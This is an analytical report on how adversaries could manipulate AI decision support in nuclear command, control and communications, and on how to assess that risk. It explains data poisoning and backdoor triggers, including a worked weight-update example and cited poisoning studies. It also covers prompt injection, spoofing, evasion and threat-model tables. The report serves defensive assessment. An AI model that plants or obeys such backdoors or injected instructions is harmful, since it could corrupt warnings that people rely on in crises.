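# Adversarial manipulation of AI decision support in a nuclear crisis: how it could work and how to assess the risk

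## Nuclear warning, crisis decisions and the place of AI

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn a nuclear-armed state of attack and carry its leaders' orders to nuclear forces. Computers have done part of the warning work since the 1950s. Armed forces are now looking at newer software for it: machine learning that picks out missile launches from background clutter, programs that merge data from many sensors into one picture, and language models that summarise reports or set out options. These are all AI decision support, which is software that detects, merges, summarises or recommends but leaves the decision to people.

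An adversary who cannot reach another state's nuclear weapons may still be able to manipulate the AI software that supports decisions about them. It could tamper with the software's training data, feed it false signals during a crisis, or exploit its known tendencies. The aim would be to make people decide wrongly, whether by raising a needless alert, striking in answer to an attack that never happened, or hesitating in the face of a real one. Judging how exposed a system is requires first knowing where the software is used within it and what people do with the output. The United States publishes more about its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than other nuclear powers do, so most of what an outsider can learn concerns the American system.

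### One warning, from satellite to president

Infrared sensors on the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect the heat of a missile's exhaust plume. In *On the Precipice*, a study of American NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) expects SBIRS to give the first indication of a ballistic missile attack. The satellites send their data to ground stations, where software marks possible launches for crews to review. Ground radars then detect the missile as it climbs. The radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain have overlapping coverage of the short routes over the pole, and others are in Massachusetts, California and North Dakota. Radars measure an object's position and speed, which lets crews estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land.

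NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, assesses whether an attack is real. During the Cold War the United States kept it separate from the command that would carry out a strike, so that the same people would not both judge the warning and fire back. If the indications hold up, officers convene a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. They review the warning data in the first conferences, hold a missile attack conference once the signs of a launch grow stronger, and oversee the sending of orders in the last. Together, the conferences connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

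Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. He chooses from prepared strike plans, which Strategic Command can adapt to the crisis, and proves his identity with codes on a card he keeps near him. The Pentagon's command centre turns his choice into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once to bombers, missile crews and submarines. Commanders can recall bombers, but nobody can disable an intercontinental missile after launch.

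According to Hays, all of this must fit within 15 to 30 minutes of warning in an intercontinental attack, and within only minutes if the missile comes from a submarine or a regional launcher, or is a hypersonic weapon. Open sources do not reliably divide that total among detection, assessment, conference and decision, so any exact figure for the president's share is an estimate. The steps compete for the same time, so a minute spent arguing over a doubtful radar return leaves the president a minute less to decide.

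How much the deadline constrains a leader depends on policy as well as physics. A state can plan to launch once it has confirmed an attack, wait for the first detonations, or ride out the whole strike and respond afterwards. The United States plans for elements of all three and deliberately leaves open which it would choose. A leader who is prepared to ride out the attack has no fifteen-minute deadline, so manipulation that relies on haste is much less effective.

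Leaders who launch on warning may have minutes, but in other crises they have days or weeks, as the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. In that time, intelligence reports pile up, forces move to higher alert, and officials form a view of what the other side intends. Hays's hypothetical crisis begins with months of cyberattacks, including attempts to poison the training data of AI systems. Russia then disperses its mobile missiles, and finally American sensors register ambiguous heat signatures and odd radar returns from the Arctic, with no missile yet in the air. How officials interpret these signals will depend a good deal on what they have read in the preceding weeks. Manipulation can therefore work quickly, through warning data, or slowly, through the intelligence officials read beforehand, and different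 software handles each.

### Always, never, and two kinds of sensor

NC3 must meet two competing demands. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and they must never be usable without that order. Officers call the first demand positive control and the second negative control.

Much of the hardware and procedure serves the "never" half, including electronic locks on most American warheads, the rule that two people must act together, and codes that show an order to be genuine. These negative controls stop unauthorised launches, but they don't help if a false warning convinces the president to order a launch, because the order would be authentic and the crews would have no reason to refuse it. Protection against that mistake has to come earlier, from the quality of the warning and the judgement of the people in the conference. AI decision support would also be used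 at this earlier stage.

The main technical protection at that stage is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radars, should confirm an attack warning. The Defense Department issued guidance to this effect after false alarms in 1979 and 1980, although according to Hays the term does not appear in any unclassified government document.

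The case for different physics comes down to multiplication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over some period the infrared system has one chance in 1,000 of reporting an attack that is not there, and the radar network has the same. If the errors are independent, both report the phantom with a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Now add a single cause that can fool both together, such as a shared piece of software or one well-planned attack, and give it a probability *c* of one in 10,000. The chance of a joint error becomes

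*c* + (1 − *c*) × 1/1,000,000,

which is about one in 9,900. That is roughly a hundred times worse, and nearly all of it comes from *c*. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault or one attack that makes several supposedly independent channels wrong together. Where one is possible, a better radar or a better satellite hardly changes the total.

The rule is also less strict in practice than it sounds. Hays remarks that SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the president, so deceiving a single sensor could start the conferences even if it could not determine their outcome. The United States has closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves it more exposed to missiles from that direction and makes radar confirmation harder to get. Newer satellites, cheaper and more numerous, are also joining the warning network. Unlike SBIRS, they have not been formally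 certified to perform as intended even under attack. Hays asks how much weight crews should give to their data but does not answer the question.

### The kinds of AI that could sit on this path

Automation in nuclear warning is old and mostly simple. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes missile-warning systems that use rule-based programs to identify a launch and its trajectory and then pass the result to human operators for validation. These programs are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. An inspector can also read their rules. Security planners have historically preferred such systems. Newer kinds of software are less transparent but perform better on messy data.

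| Kind of software | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Signal classifier | Measurements of one object or event, such as heat signature, speed, shape and altitude | A label (missile or not), often with a confidence score |
| Data fusion | Tracks, images and reports from many sensors and agencies | One merged picture, with alerts |
| Language model | Text: intelligence reports, messages, plans, a staff officer's question | A summary, an assessment or a set of options in prose |
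| Targeting aid | The merged picture, imagery and databases of possible targets | A ranked and updated list of targets |

A signal classifier can report an attack or launch that is not there (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a missed alarm). If engineers set the program to require more evidence before it marks a launch, false alarms fall but missed alarms rise, and requiring less evidence has the opposite effect. The Space Force wants help because of the volume of false tracks. Its personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to Space Systems Command, which buys the service's satellites and ground systems. Only five or six events a month are therefore real. Crews dismiss the false tracks at their consoles, so they do not reach a conference.

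Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the defence company Northrop Grumman has developed machine-learning software that cuts the false tracks from SBIRS satellites by 80%. If that cut applied to the whole 1,200, about 240 false tracks would remain for every real one. Crews would have fewer false tracks to check but would still spend nearly all their time on them. For an assessor, the share of real launches that the software wrongly discards is more important, because an attacker who wants to hide a launch would try to increase it.

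Data fusion combines the sensor reports that dual phenomenology keeps separate. If the conference sees only the merged picture, an error in the merging can look like agreement between a satellite and a radar. A common-cause failure would arise more naturally here than anywhere else on the path. Hays therefore wants fusion software to preserve the separate indications from independent sensors while it sorts launches from decoys.

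Language models belong mostly to the slow path. Hays imagines tools that simulate an adversary's reactions and point out options that staff had overlooked, much like a war game run alongside the crisis. Shanahan is much more doubtful, and judged in 2025 that even advanced language models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. Models have become much more capable since then, but his other worry applies however capable they are. An analyst outside the nuclear system could use a language model for an ordinary assessment that feeds into another, and the people who draft nuclear options might never learn that a model shaped what they are reading.

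Targeting aids come last in the sequence, so earlier errors can carry through to them. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle. Sensors detect a launch, analysis software works out the trajectory and likely impact, and the targeting program reorders its list accordingly. An adversary who faked a launch would therefore also change the options presented to the president, without tampering with the targeting program.

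### What is in use, what is planned, what is conjecture

Data fusion is the best documented of the warning tools in use. According to Mishra and Reiner, NORAD's Pathfinder programme merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that were previously kept in separate systems. The Space Force is also replacing the ground software for its warning satellites through a programme called FORGE. *Sense, Make Sense, Win* (Sodders) says FORGE is meant to gather and fuse data from old and new satellites and ground sensors, then get the result quickly to American and allied forces. Space Operations Command announced that a warning squadron in Colorado had accepted FORGE's mission data processing into operations on 23 September 2025. Such processing need not involve machine learning, so the acceptance is evidence only that data fusion is in service. *Before the Warning Becomes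 a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) stresses that human operators still interpret what these semi-automated systems report.

Outside the nuclear mission, AI adoption has gone much further. Agahi reports that American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran. Language models already handle classified work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a hurried change of supplier and the early deployment of frontier models tuned for military use. (GenAI.mil, the portal through which ordinary Defense Department staff use commercial language models, is an office tool and not part of NC3.) The change of supplier matters to an assessor because tests on one company's model may reveal little about how its replacement behaves, and the replacement can arrive within months.

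Northrop's classifier was scheduled for the SBIRS ground stations in 2025, but that does not prove it entered service, so it is counted here as a plan. The most ambitious public plan is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals published in September 2026 by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. The software would take in live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports, and issue alerts with confidence scores. It should display a result within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Five seconds is about half of one per cent of a fifteen-minute warning, so the program would use little of the time available in a nuclear crisis.

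The request concerns space and missile threats, and its problem statement does not mention nuclear warning. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places the request in the context of missile defence, where operators with too few interceptors must quickly choose what to shoot at. Two features would matter a great deal if the software or its output ever reached NC3. The software would send results directly to other machines as well as to people, and it would support "automated workflows" alongside those in which an analyst checks each alert. The unit also asks for visible reasoning, a record of where the data came from, and documentation of the training and test data, all of which an assessor would want.

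Anything beyond this is conjecture, and experts disagree about it. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI into American NC3 is already under way. Shanahan wrote two months later that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into NC3 or into formal nuclear decision procedures. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since NORAD's fusion software counts as AI in NC3 under one definition and as ordinary automation under another. Saltini and colleagues also cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories, but this is weak evidence, because a laboratory can test a model on research problems without any warning centre relying on one. Their stronger evidence is that the head of Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human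 decision-making". That is still only an intention, and Hays finds that the United States has made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points.

The most recent expert judgement fits this cautious reading. In June, the online strategy journal War on the Rocks (2026) asked Paul Scharre and Michael Depp to revisit an earlier essay on AI and nuclear stability. They answered that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, except for continuing work on AI in the cybersecurity of NC3. An assessor in late 2026 should therefore expect to find rule-based warning and data fusion in the nuclear system itself, learned classifiers at its edge, and language models in neighbouring systems, from which their summaries can still enter the nuclear system.

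Outsiders know very little about other countries' systems. Published accounts describe how command is organised but hardly cover software. Russia, like the United States, runs a large system of Cold War design under a single decision-maker. China's system is simpler and has less old hardware, so Saltini and colleagues infer that it could adopt new technology faster, but whether it has done so is unclear. India and Pakistan centralise command near their political capitals, which concentrates the risk in a few places. China and the United States publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over nuclear use, but the pledge does not specify what software may inform those humans. The lack of public information matters because, as Shanahan warns, believing that a rival has handed part of its nuclear decisions to AI could be destabilising whether or not the belief is true.

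### Routes of manipulation, and how a crisis can get away from everyone

In data poisoning, an adversary tampers with the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves wrongly. The tampering may be finished months before any crisis. A backdoor is a planted fault that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input, and until then the model passes its tests. Systems that keep learning in service give an adversary more opportunities to poison their data. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its software to feed analytics back into training models, in which case a false signal could become a training example the following year.

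An adversary can feed a system false inputs while it is running. Spoofing makes a sensor or a source report something false. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misinterprets it, though a human looking at the same data may notice nothing odd. Prompt injection works on language models. The adversary places text in material that the model processes, and the model treats that text as an instruction. An assistant that summarises intercepted messages might be vulnerable to prompt injection, but a classifier of heat signatures is not.

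An adversary can exploit a model's predictable behaviour without access to the opponent's system. If it can run the same commercial model, or a closely related one, it can learn which situations lead the model to recommend a hard line. It can then stage such a situation with real troops and real statements, so all the sensor data would be accurate.

None of these routes requires an adversary who wants a nuclear war. Inadvertent escalation results from deliberate acts whose effect on the other side was not intended or foreseen, and NC3 is prone to it because many of its parts also serve conventional forces. The military's protected communications satellites, for instance, are certified for nuclear use but carry mostly conventional traffic. A state might corrupt a data-fusion program only to blind its opponent's missile defences during a few hours of conventional fighting. If the same program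 also fed the nuclear warning centre, officers there might mistake the failure for the start of a first strike.

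## Who might manipulate the system, and what they would want

A commander who wants to blind missile defences for a few hours and an extremist who wants to start a nuclear war might both corrupt the same data-fusion program. An assessor cannot tell which of them to plan for by inspecting the software, so the assessment starts with a threat model, a statement of who the attackers are, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. Each entry should be specific enough for a tester to try the attack and for an intelligence officer to dispute it. "A hostile state may compromise the system" is too vague. A usable entry would be that a regional rival, working only from public information, moves its mobile missiles in a pattern that leads a language model to summarise the movement as routine.

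By 2018, specialists were treating manipulation as a separate problem from ordinary error. Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) reported on three workshops that the RAND Corporation held in 2017, and sorted expert opinion into three camps. "Complacents" thought nuclear war too complex for AI to change much, "Alarmists" wanted AI kept out of it, and "Subversionists" asked whether an adversary could trick the software, however good it was. The workshops discussed an AI adviser with no connection to the launchers. Many experts feared that an enemy could subvert even a very capable adviser by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs.

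These were opinions, and the demonstrations behind them came from fields such as image recognition and antivirus software, not from any warning system. But even without those examples, a low error rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of how software will perform when someone is trying to make it fail.

In an Atlantic Council report, *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the damage changes once commanders depend on the software to see and decide. If she is right, an assessor can borrow most of the method from ordinary computer security and focus on what is specific to a nuclear crisis, starting with the attacker's aims.

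### Four aims, and who gains from each

A false alarm is most useful to someone who wants two other countries to fight. A nuclear rival has far less to gain from a convincing false warning of attack, but it might still find a small false alarm useful. If a spoofed signal sends bombers to their dispersal airfields, the rival can watch how they get there. After enough small false alarms, crews may also learn to dismiss a real one.

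A state that is about to act would benefit from a **missed alarm**. Geist and Lohn imagine an adversary that believes it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the software will classify as harmless while the missiles are on their way. This belief is dangerous even if it is false, because a state that wrongly thinks it can evade detection may still strike. A state may also want to fool the software for defensive reasons. If its deterrent depends on mobile missiles, it may want to hide them from the software that hunts for them, and Geist and Lohn note that confidence in its ability to do so could calm it.

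**Paralysis.** An attacker who cannot control what the software reports may instead try to make people distrust it. Kunertova warns that an adversary could flood decision-support systems with noisy data, and that operators may struggle to tell interference from an ordinary breakdown. The likely beneficiary is a state trying to seize territory quickly, which needs its opponents to spend the first day arguing about whether to trust their systems. Paralysis is probably the easiest of the four aims to achieve because the attacker only has to create doubt, and a well-timed leak claiming that the system has been hacked might be enough.

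A manipulator might want the system's advice to lean towards force or away from it. A state that has just taken territory would want its opponent's staff to see few military options. A push towards force could serve a third party that wants war, or a rival hoping its opponent will overreact and lose international support. It could also serve an ally that fears abandonment, which an assessor would miss by considering only declared enemies.

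### Why a nuclear rival might take the risk

A state has an excellent reason not to convince a nuclear-armed enemy that missiles are on the way: the enemy may fire back. The objection can be put as a small calculation. Suppose a manipulation brings the attacker a gain *G* if it goes to plan and a loss *L* if the victim responds with nuclear weapons, and let *p* be the chance of that response. On average the attack pays only if

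(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the harm from retaliation would be 10,000 times the attacker's possible gain (an invented figure, and probably too low), *p* has to be below about one in 10,000 for the manipulation to be worthwhile. No planner could be that sure how a frightened leader would respond to a convincing false attack. So the objection mostly holds for a rival state faking a full missile strike, and an assessor should treat that entry as unlikely.

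It is much weaker against other aims. A state that hides its own moves or slows its opponent's response wants its opponent to react less, so the manipulation itself may carry a small *p*. A state that has already decided on a first strike has accepted the risk of retaliation, and its planners would see blinding the warning system as a way to reduce that risk.

A government trying to coerce a rival might want the danger that tampering creates. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, cite the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance". Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear power would be irrational, but it may be rational to raise the risk that events get out of control, if the other side gives way first. A government that let its rival discover tampering in the rival's warning network could be using this strategy. Doing so would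 be extraordinarily reckless, and the rival could then repair the network.

An attacker might also get *p* wrong. Kunertova lists cyber operators, electronic warfare units, special forces and conventional strike forces among those who might degrade military AI. If such a unit's planners do not know that a program also serves nuclear warning, they will put *p* at zero and go ahead. This case requires only shared software and an ordinary gap in intelligence, not a reckless government, so it deserves more of an assessor's time than the faked missile strike.

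If the retaliation will fall on somebody else, a third party's *L* shrinks to the harm it would suffer if it were found out.

### Catalytic nuclear war

Strategists call this last case catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party provokes a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. This never happened, and many scholars consider the idea unworkable.

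Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that it has become more plausible. The third party no longer needs a bomb if it can manipulate the information on which others decide. In a summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson describes a "double-sided" attack, in which the third party deceives both states at once so that each blames the other. He adds three fictional scenarios:

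- A non-state group runs a cyber operation against two rivals, and each takes it for the other's work.
- During a period of tension, someone floods social media and open mapping platforms with false satellite images of one side's mobile launchers on the move.
- A state hires hackers to plant a fabricated video in another country's AI-assisted intelligence system, showing a rival's commanders plotting a first strike.

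All three scenarios end in a pre-emptive attack, but only after a chain of failures. Johnson accepts that analysts might expose the false images in time, or that the accused government might clear itself through a private channel. He also thinks less sophisticated groups probably couldn't attack warning satellites and radars directly, although he expects AI to make this easier. The scenarios are useful for writing threat-model entries, but they are not evidence of how often this kind of manipulation would work.

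The nearest thing to a real case is from December 2016. A website called AWD News ran a headline saying Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent ground troops into Syria. The story attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had already left the post. On 23 December Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too", according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Israel's defence ministry called the reports "entirely false", the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016). Asif later deleted the tweet and the two sides smoothed the matter over, according to NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks.

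The episode shows that a senior official of a nuclear state can respond publicly to a crude forgery before anyone has checked it. However, it involved no AI or warning system, a tweet is far less serious than a launch order, and whoever wrote the story may not have wanted a war. The forgery could have been caught, because it named the wrong minister and, as Dawn noticed, its opening paragraph contradicted its headline. A language model summarising the day's news might have flagged both mistakes, or it might equally have reduced the page to one sentence about an Israeli threat and left the mistakes out. An assessor can test which of these a model does.

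Timing would also matter, and Israel and Pakistan were not in a crisis with each other. Johnson points instead to the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when two nuclear states with a disputed border were responding to terrorism amid a surge of claims on social media. Militant groups in such a conflict may want the two governments to fight, so an assessor looking at South Asia should rank third parties much higher among the possible manipulators.

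### Advertising an automatic response

A third party could more easily trigger a launch if a state announced exactly which signal would cause one. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a government could gain from such an announcement. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its troops there. In one version, Vladimir Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed the order.

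In a September 2023 study, 800 citizens each read about a Russian nuclear threat in which either an automatic system or Putin would make the final decision. Those who read about the automatic system rated the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and the risk of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. They were also more inclined to back down, with 20% strongly opposed to crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. A second study, of about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, left out the blunt statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

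The third study, in October 2024, involved 117 Members of Parliament. Because the group was small, each MP saw both versions, in random order. Support for crossing the red line was about nine points lower under the automatic threat. Yet the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% either way, and their estimates of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less certain of their estimate when a machine was involved, or that they thought a doomsday computer would be an easier excuse to give voters. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

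The survey respondents were told that the machine was real and switched on, which is the first thing people would doubt in an actual crisis. The mixed results also leave the size of the advantage uncertain. They do support the narrower conclusion that a leader could reasonably expect some bargaining benefit from automating a threat and publicizing the automation. Britain, France, the United States and China have all made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

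A threat of automatic retaliation has to be public to be credible, so any attacker can learn which signal to imitate. Automation also removes the person who might have noticed that the signal was false. Someone who wanted Russia and NATO to fight would only have to make the warning system register a launch or a deployment of aircraft, rather than persuade a president. NATO would have a strong motive to disable the trigger in secret. Schwartz and Horowitz mention both dangers, that hackers could start a war between their enemies and that a state could block retaliation before striking first.

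How easily an attacker could set off a launch system depends on what the system responds to. The Soviet system known as Dead Hand used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, then checked whether it could still reach the leadership. It passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker only if it could not. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). An attacker would have had to imitate a nuclear explosion on several kinds of sensor, cut the communications and then deceive the officer. The imagined Russian system could fire in response to aircraft movements, which are constant in a crisis and far easier to simulate.

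An automatic launcher is not AI decision support, because no person decides whether to launch. But a milder form of the same weakness exists when a government publicly ties its response to a particular warning, or when staff routinely follow the software's recommendations above a known threshold.

### What attackers know and can reach

The attacks worth worrying about are those that someone has both the motive and the access to carry out. Ranking attackers from least to most access is useful because each step up allows more kinds of attack but is open to fewer people.

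The attacker with the least access has **public information only**, such as speeches, procurement notices and published doctrine. Geist and Lohn stress that an attacker can manipulate inputs without access to the trained system, so a well-guarded model can still be vulnerable. In a nuclear crisis, the input might be a particular arrangement of forces or a series of official statements in a chosen order. States can arrange both, while a militant group can publish forged material but cannot move a missile brigade.

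An attacker with a copy of the same commercial model can test attacks in private as often as it likes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that military decision support relies partly on commercial frontier models, and that Anthropic's Claude is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and analysis software. The Pentagon has since been changing suppliers, which would make some of an attacker's testing useless. Military versions may also have extra training, different instructions and classified data, so an attack that works on the public model may fail on the military one.

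**A supplier**, or an intruder in a supplier's network, can tamper with training data, the model or a software update before the customer receives it. The supplier may not know exactly where the product will end up, but it can reach systems that no outsider could connect to. Johnson argues that malware could likewise get aboard missile submarines during construction, maintenance or a software update. People once thought these submarines were safe because no outside network reaches them.

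**Inside access** is the most powerful kind of access and the rarest. Geist and Lohn observe that an insider can replace training data. An intruder with the same access could also alter the model's result before it reaches the screen, in which case the model may be working perfectly and will pass every test.

Kunertova recommends that NATO keep its sensitive AI opaque to adversaries as a form of deterrence. Geist and Lohn start from an old rule of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, and consider it dangerous to assume that an adversary cannot obtain the algorithm. An assessor can accept both views by keeping the model secret but testing it as if the adversary had it. For any system built on a commercial model, the weakest attacker worth simulating is therefore one who has a copy of that model.

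### Cheaper hacking, and the limits of test ranges

The frontier models of 2026 can do much of the work of a cyberattack. They read unfamiliar code, find flaws, write programs that exploit them, and work through a network in many steps with little supervision. Skilled labour used to be a large part of the cost of an attack, so more groups can now afford to try breaking into a supplier's systems, a contractor's email or an unclassified database. Defenders can use the same tools to repair flaws, but equipment that needs months of certification before any change will benefit slowly. The cost of recruiting an insider or getting physically close to a closed network has not fallen in the same way.

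Having these skills does not mean a model could break into NC3. Evaluators measure them on test ranges, which are practice networks built to contain a route to the goal. A range usually runs familiar software, and the model can often try again after a mistake without anyone removing it from the network. Nuclear command networks are classified and closed to the public internet, and they use old and specially built equipment that an outsider cannot easily practise on. A failed attempt may alert the defenders. Even after getting in, an intruder who wanted to present a president with a believable attack would have to create signals that agree across satellites and radars, at a moment when the crisis makes them plausible.

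If attackers failed to break into a simulated system on a cyber range, that would be poor evidence that the real one is safe, because ranges seldom include a bribed technician or a corrupted update from a trusted supplier. Only an authorised test of the actual system, including its suppliers and maintenance, could establish how hard it is to break into.

The entries below are for an imaginary warning centre that uses a commercial language model to summarise reports and shares its data-fusion software with missile defence. The priorities are illustrative judgements.

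| Attacker and aim | Knowledge and reach | What to test | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state hiding its preparations | Public information and a copy of the language model | Whether summaries still flag real movements staged to look routine | High: clear motive, cheap access |
| Rival's conventional forces blinding missile defences | A supplier of the shared fusion software | What nuclear warning crews see when the software fails | High: the attacker may not know about the nuclear link |
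| Third party wanting a war | Public information and forged reports | Whether several forged reports pass as independent confirmation | Medium, but high in a crisis like that of 2019 |
| Rival state faking a missile attack | Inside access to both satellite and radar channels | Whether one fault can corrupt both | Low likelihood, but too destructive to drop |

An assessor would need to revise such a list whenever the centre changed its model, its supplier or its connections to other systems. The list will also have gaps. Geist and Lohn point out that simulated attacks are fully effective only if testers can imagine everything an adversary might do, and they call this an "impossibly tall order".

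## Checking training data and models for poisoning

An assessor can look for poisoning in the training data or in the finished model. A customer of a commercial language model may see only its answers, not its training data or weights.

### How altered examples change a model

A model that learns from examples contains many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs an example through the model, compares the output with a label meant to give the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this thousands or billions of times. Anyone who supplies an example or a label therefore slightly influences the weights, even if the label is false.

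An imaginary launch classifier with three weights is enough to show how a backdoor gets in. For each record it computes

score = *a* + *w* × *h* + *v* × *t*,

where *h* is the strength of the heat signature, *t* is 1 if the record contains some unusual mark and 0 if it does not, and *a*, *w* and *v* are the weights. The program converts the score into a probability *p* that the event is a launch. The label *y* is 1 for a launch and 0 for anything else. After each record, the usual training rule changes *v* by

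η × (*y* − *p*) × *t*,

where η is a small step size. On an ordinary record *t* is 0, so *v* does not move, and a million clean records would leave it exactly where it was. A launch record that has the mark and a false label of "harmless" pulls *v* down. It also pulls on *a* and *w*, but the clean records pull those back. After enough such records *v* is so negative that a strong heat signature with the mark gets a low score, while the program still classifies everything else correctly.

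Unlike a backdoor, which leaves ordinary performance intact, random mislabelling across the archive affects every weight and makes the program worse at its whole job, so an ordinary test will probably reveal it. In real networks, many tasks use the same weights, so clean data does weaken a backdoor somewhat, but the toy version still explains why the number of poisoned records can matter more than their share of the total.

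### The four parts of an attack

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by four choices the attacker makes. The poison set is the set of examples the attacker alters. The trigger is the change to an input that later sets off the fault, such as a fixed word, a style of writing or a topic. Some attacks have no added trigger, and the model misbehaves on a certain kind of natural input. The behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do. Deployment is how the poison reaches the victim, who may train a model on corrupted data or receive a finished model from someone who tampered with its training.

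The attacker in the threat model who wants a missed alarm needs four things to work: a poison set, such as archived records of one type of missile; a trigger, such as some feature of its flight; a behaviour, such as labelling it "not a missile"; and a means of deployment, such as a contractor's routine delivery of data. The trigger is the hardest for this attacker, who must reproduce it with a real missile in front of the sensor during the attack. A backdoor in a language model is much easier to trigger, because a suitable document only has to be among the reports the model reads.

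Fendley and colleagues also point out that nearly all the research concerns attackers adding or replacing material, with little on deletion. A warning archive contains so few launches that removing a handful of records might weaken a classifier's performance on one missile type, even though every remaining record would be genuine.

### What 250 documents did

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. For this joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained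 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. Using only 100 did not reliably plant the backdoor at any size. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text.

The trigger made the models write gibberish rather than state a falsehood, favour one country or recommend anything. In a warning centre, gibberish in place of a summary would not convince anyone that missiles were coming, but it would delay staff by minutes and might lead them to switch the tool off, which would suit an attacker who wants paralysis.

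Souly and colleagues also trained an existing model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. In another experiment, they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular use, so that a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

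Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen material into the training set at all. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which sensitivity to poison varied with model size and with how far training had progressed. The 250-document result is for one simple behaviour, and an assessor would be misusing it by treating it as a safe limit and accepting a dataset with 200 doubtful documents.

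*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a backdoor can survive later training on clean data. The team trained models of up to 4 billion weights on text that was 0.1% poison, then trained them on clean data to act as agents able to run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing. When the trigger was ordinary wording that the victim's own requests would contain, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. The effect grew with model size.

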